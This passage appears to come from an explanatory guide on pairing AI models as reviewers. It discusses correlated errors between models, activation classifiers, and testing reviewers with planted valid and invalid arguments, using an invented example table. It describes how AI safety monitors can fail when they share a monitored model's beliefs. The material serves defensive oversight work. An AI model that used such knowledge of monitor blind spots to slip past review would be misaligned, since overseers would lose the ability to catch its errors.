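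Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but the rate of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that rate rose slightly. These models judged single claims without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to reasoning models that review arguments.

The same paper tested whether reading a model's activations makes its errors more independent. Simple classifiers trained on the activations reduced jointly accepted false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than the models' answers. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that turn internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence, as Jack Lindsey wrote in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December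 2026).

Reviewers should also reach their own verdict before they see the first model's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that a model will adopt more wrong answers from a source whose errors resemble its own than from an equally accurate source whose errors are random. If two models share a belief, showing one the other's answer could therefore turn a possible disagreement into agreement.

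### Testing a reviewer with planted arguments

None of these studies of paired models used arguments in which logic and belief conflict, so they can't show which model to choose for catching errors caused by belief. An organisation can test this by planting arguments with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work. The planted arguments need to cover all four combinations of validity and believability, with the same logical forms used for believable and unbelievable topics. A theorem prover or the list of valid forms can supply the right answers, so the test writer's beliefs don't affect the scoring.

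Here are invented results for two reviewers who each judged 100 planted arguments of every kind:

| Planted arguments | Right verdict | Reviewer A accepts | Reviewer B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Accept | 98 | 90 |
| Valid, unbelievable | Accept | 86 | 89 |
| Invalid, believable | Reject | 30 | 14 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Reject | 2 | 13 |

Both reviewers made 48 mistakes in 400 arguments, so both are 88% accurate. But A wrongly accepted 30% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, more than twice as many as B. By the balanced formula, the content effect is 20 points for A and 1 point for B. B is the better choice for catching invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A would be better if most of the invalid arguments had absurd conclusions, which is unlikely in practice.

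The first model should judge the same planted arguments, because the reviewer's most important errors are the ones it shares with that model. Suppose the model accepts 20 of the 100 invalid believable arguments, and of those 20, A accepts 12 and B accepts 3. If A's errors were unrelated to the model's, we would expect A to accept only 6. A is therefore a worse reviewer for this model than its own error rate suggests.

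Small tests can easily mislead. The gap between 30% and 14% is very unlikely to be due to chance with 100 arguments in each cell, but it could plausibly be with 25. Even a reviewer who accepts none of 100 invalid arguments could still have an underlying error rate of about 3% on such arguments.

The test should also match real working conditions. A reviewer who will normally see the model's chain of thought should see one during the test, and a model that will normally review with little reasoning should be tested that way. The planted arguments should look like real ones, because a reviewer who recognises a logic puzzle may take more care than usual. Some should therefore be written as ordinary prose, and someone should confirm that each has only one reasonable reading.
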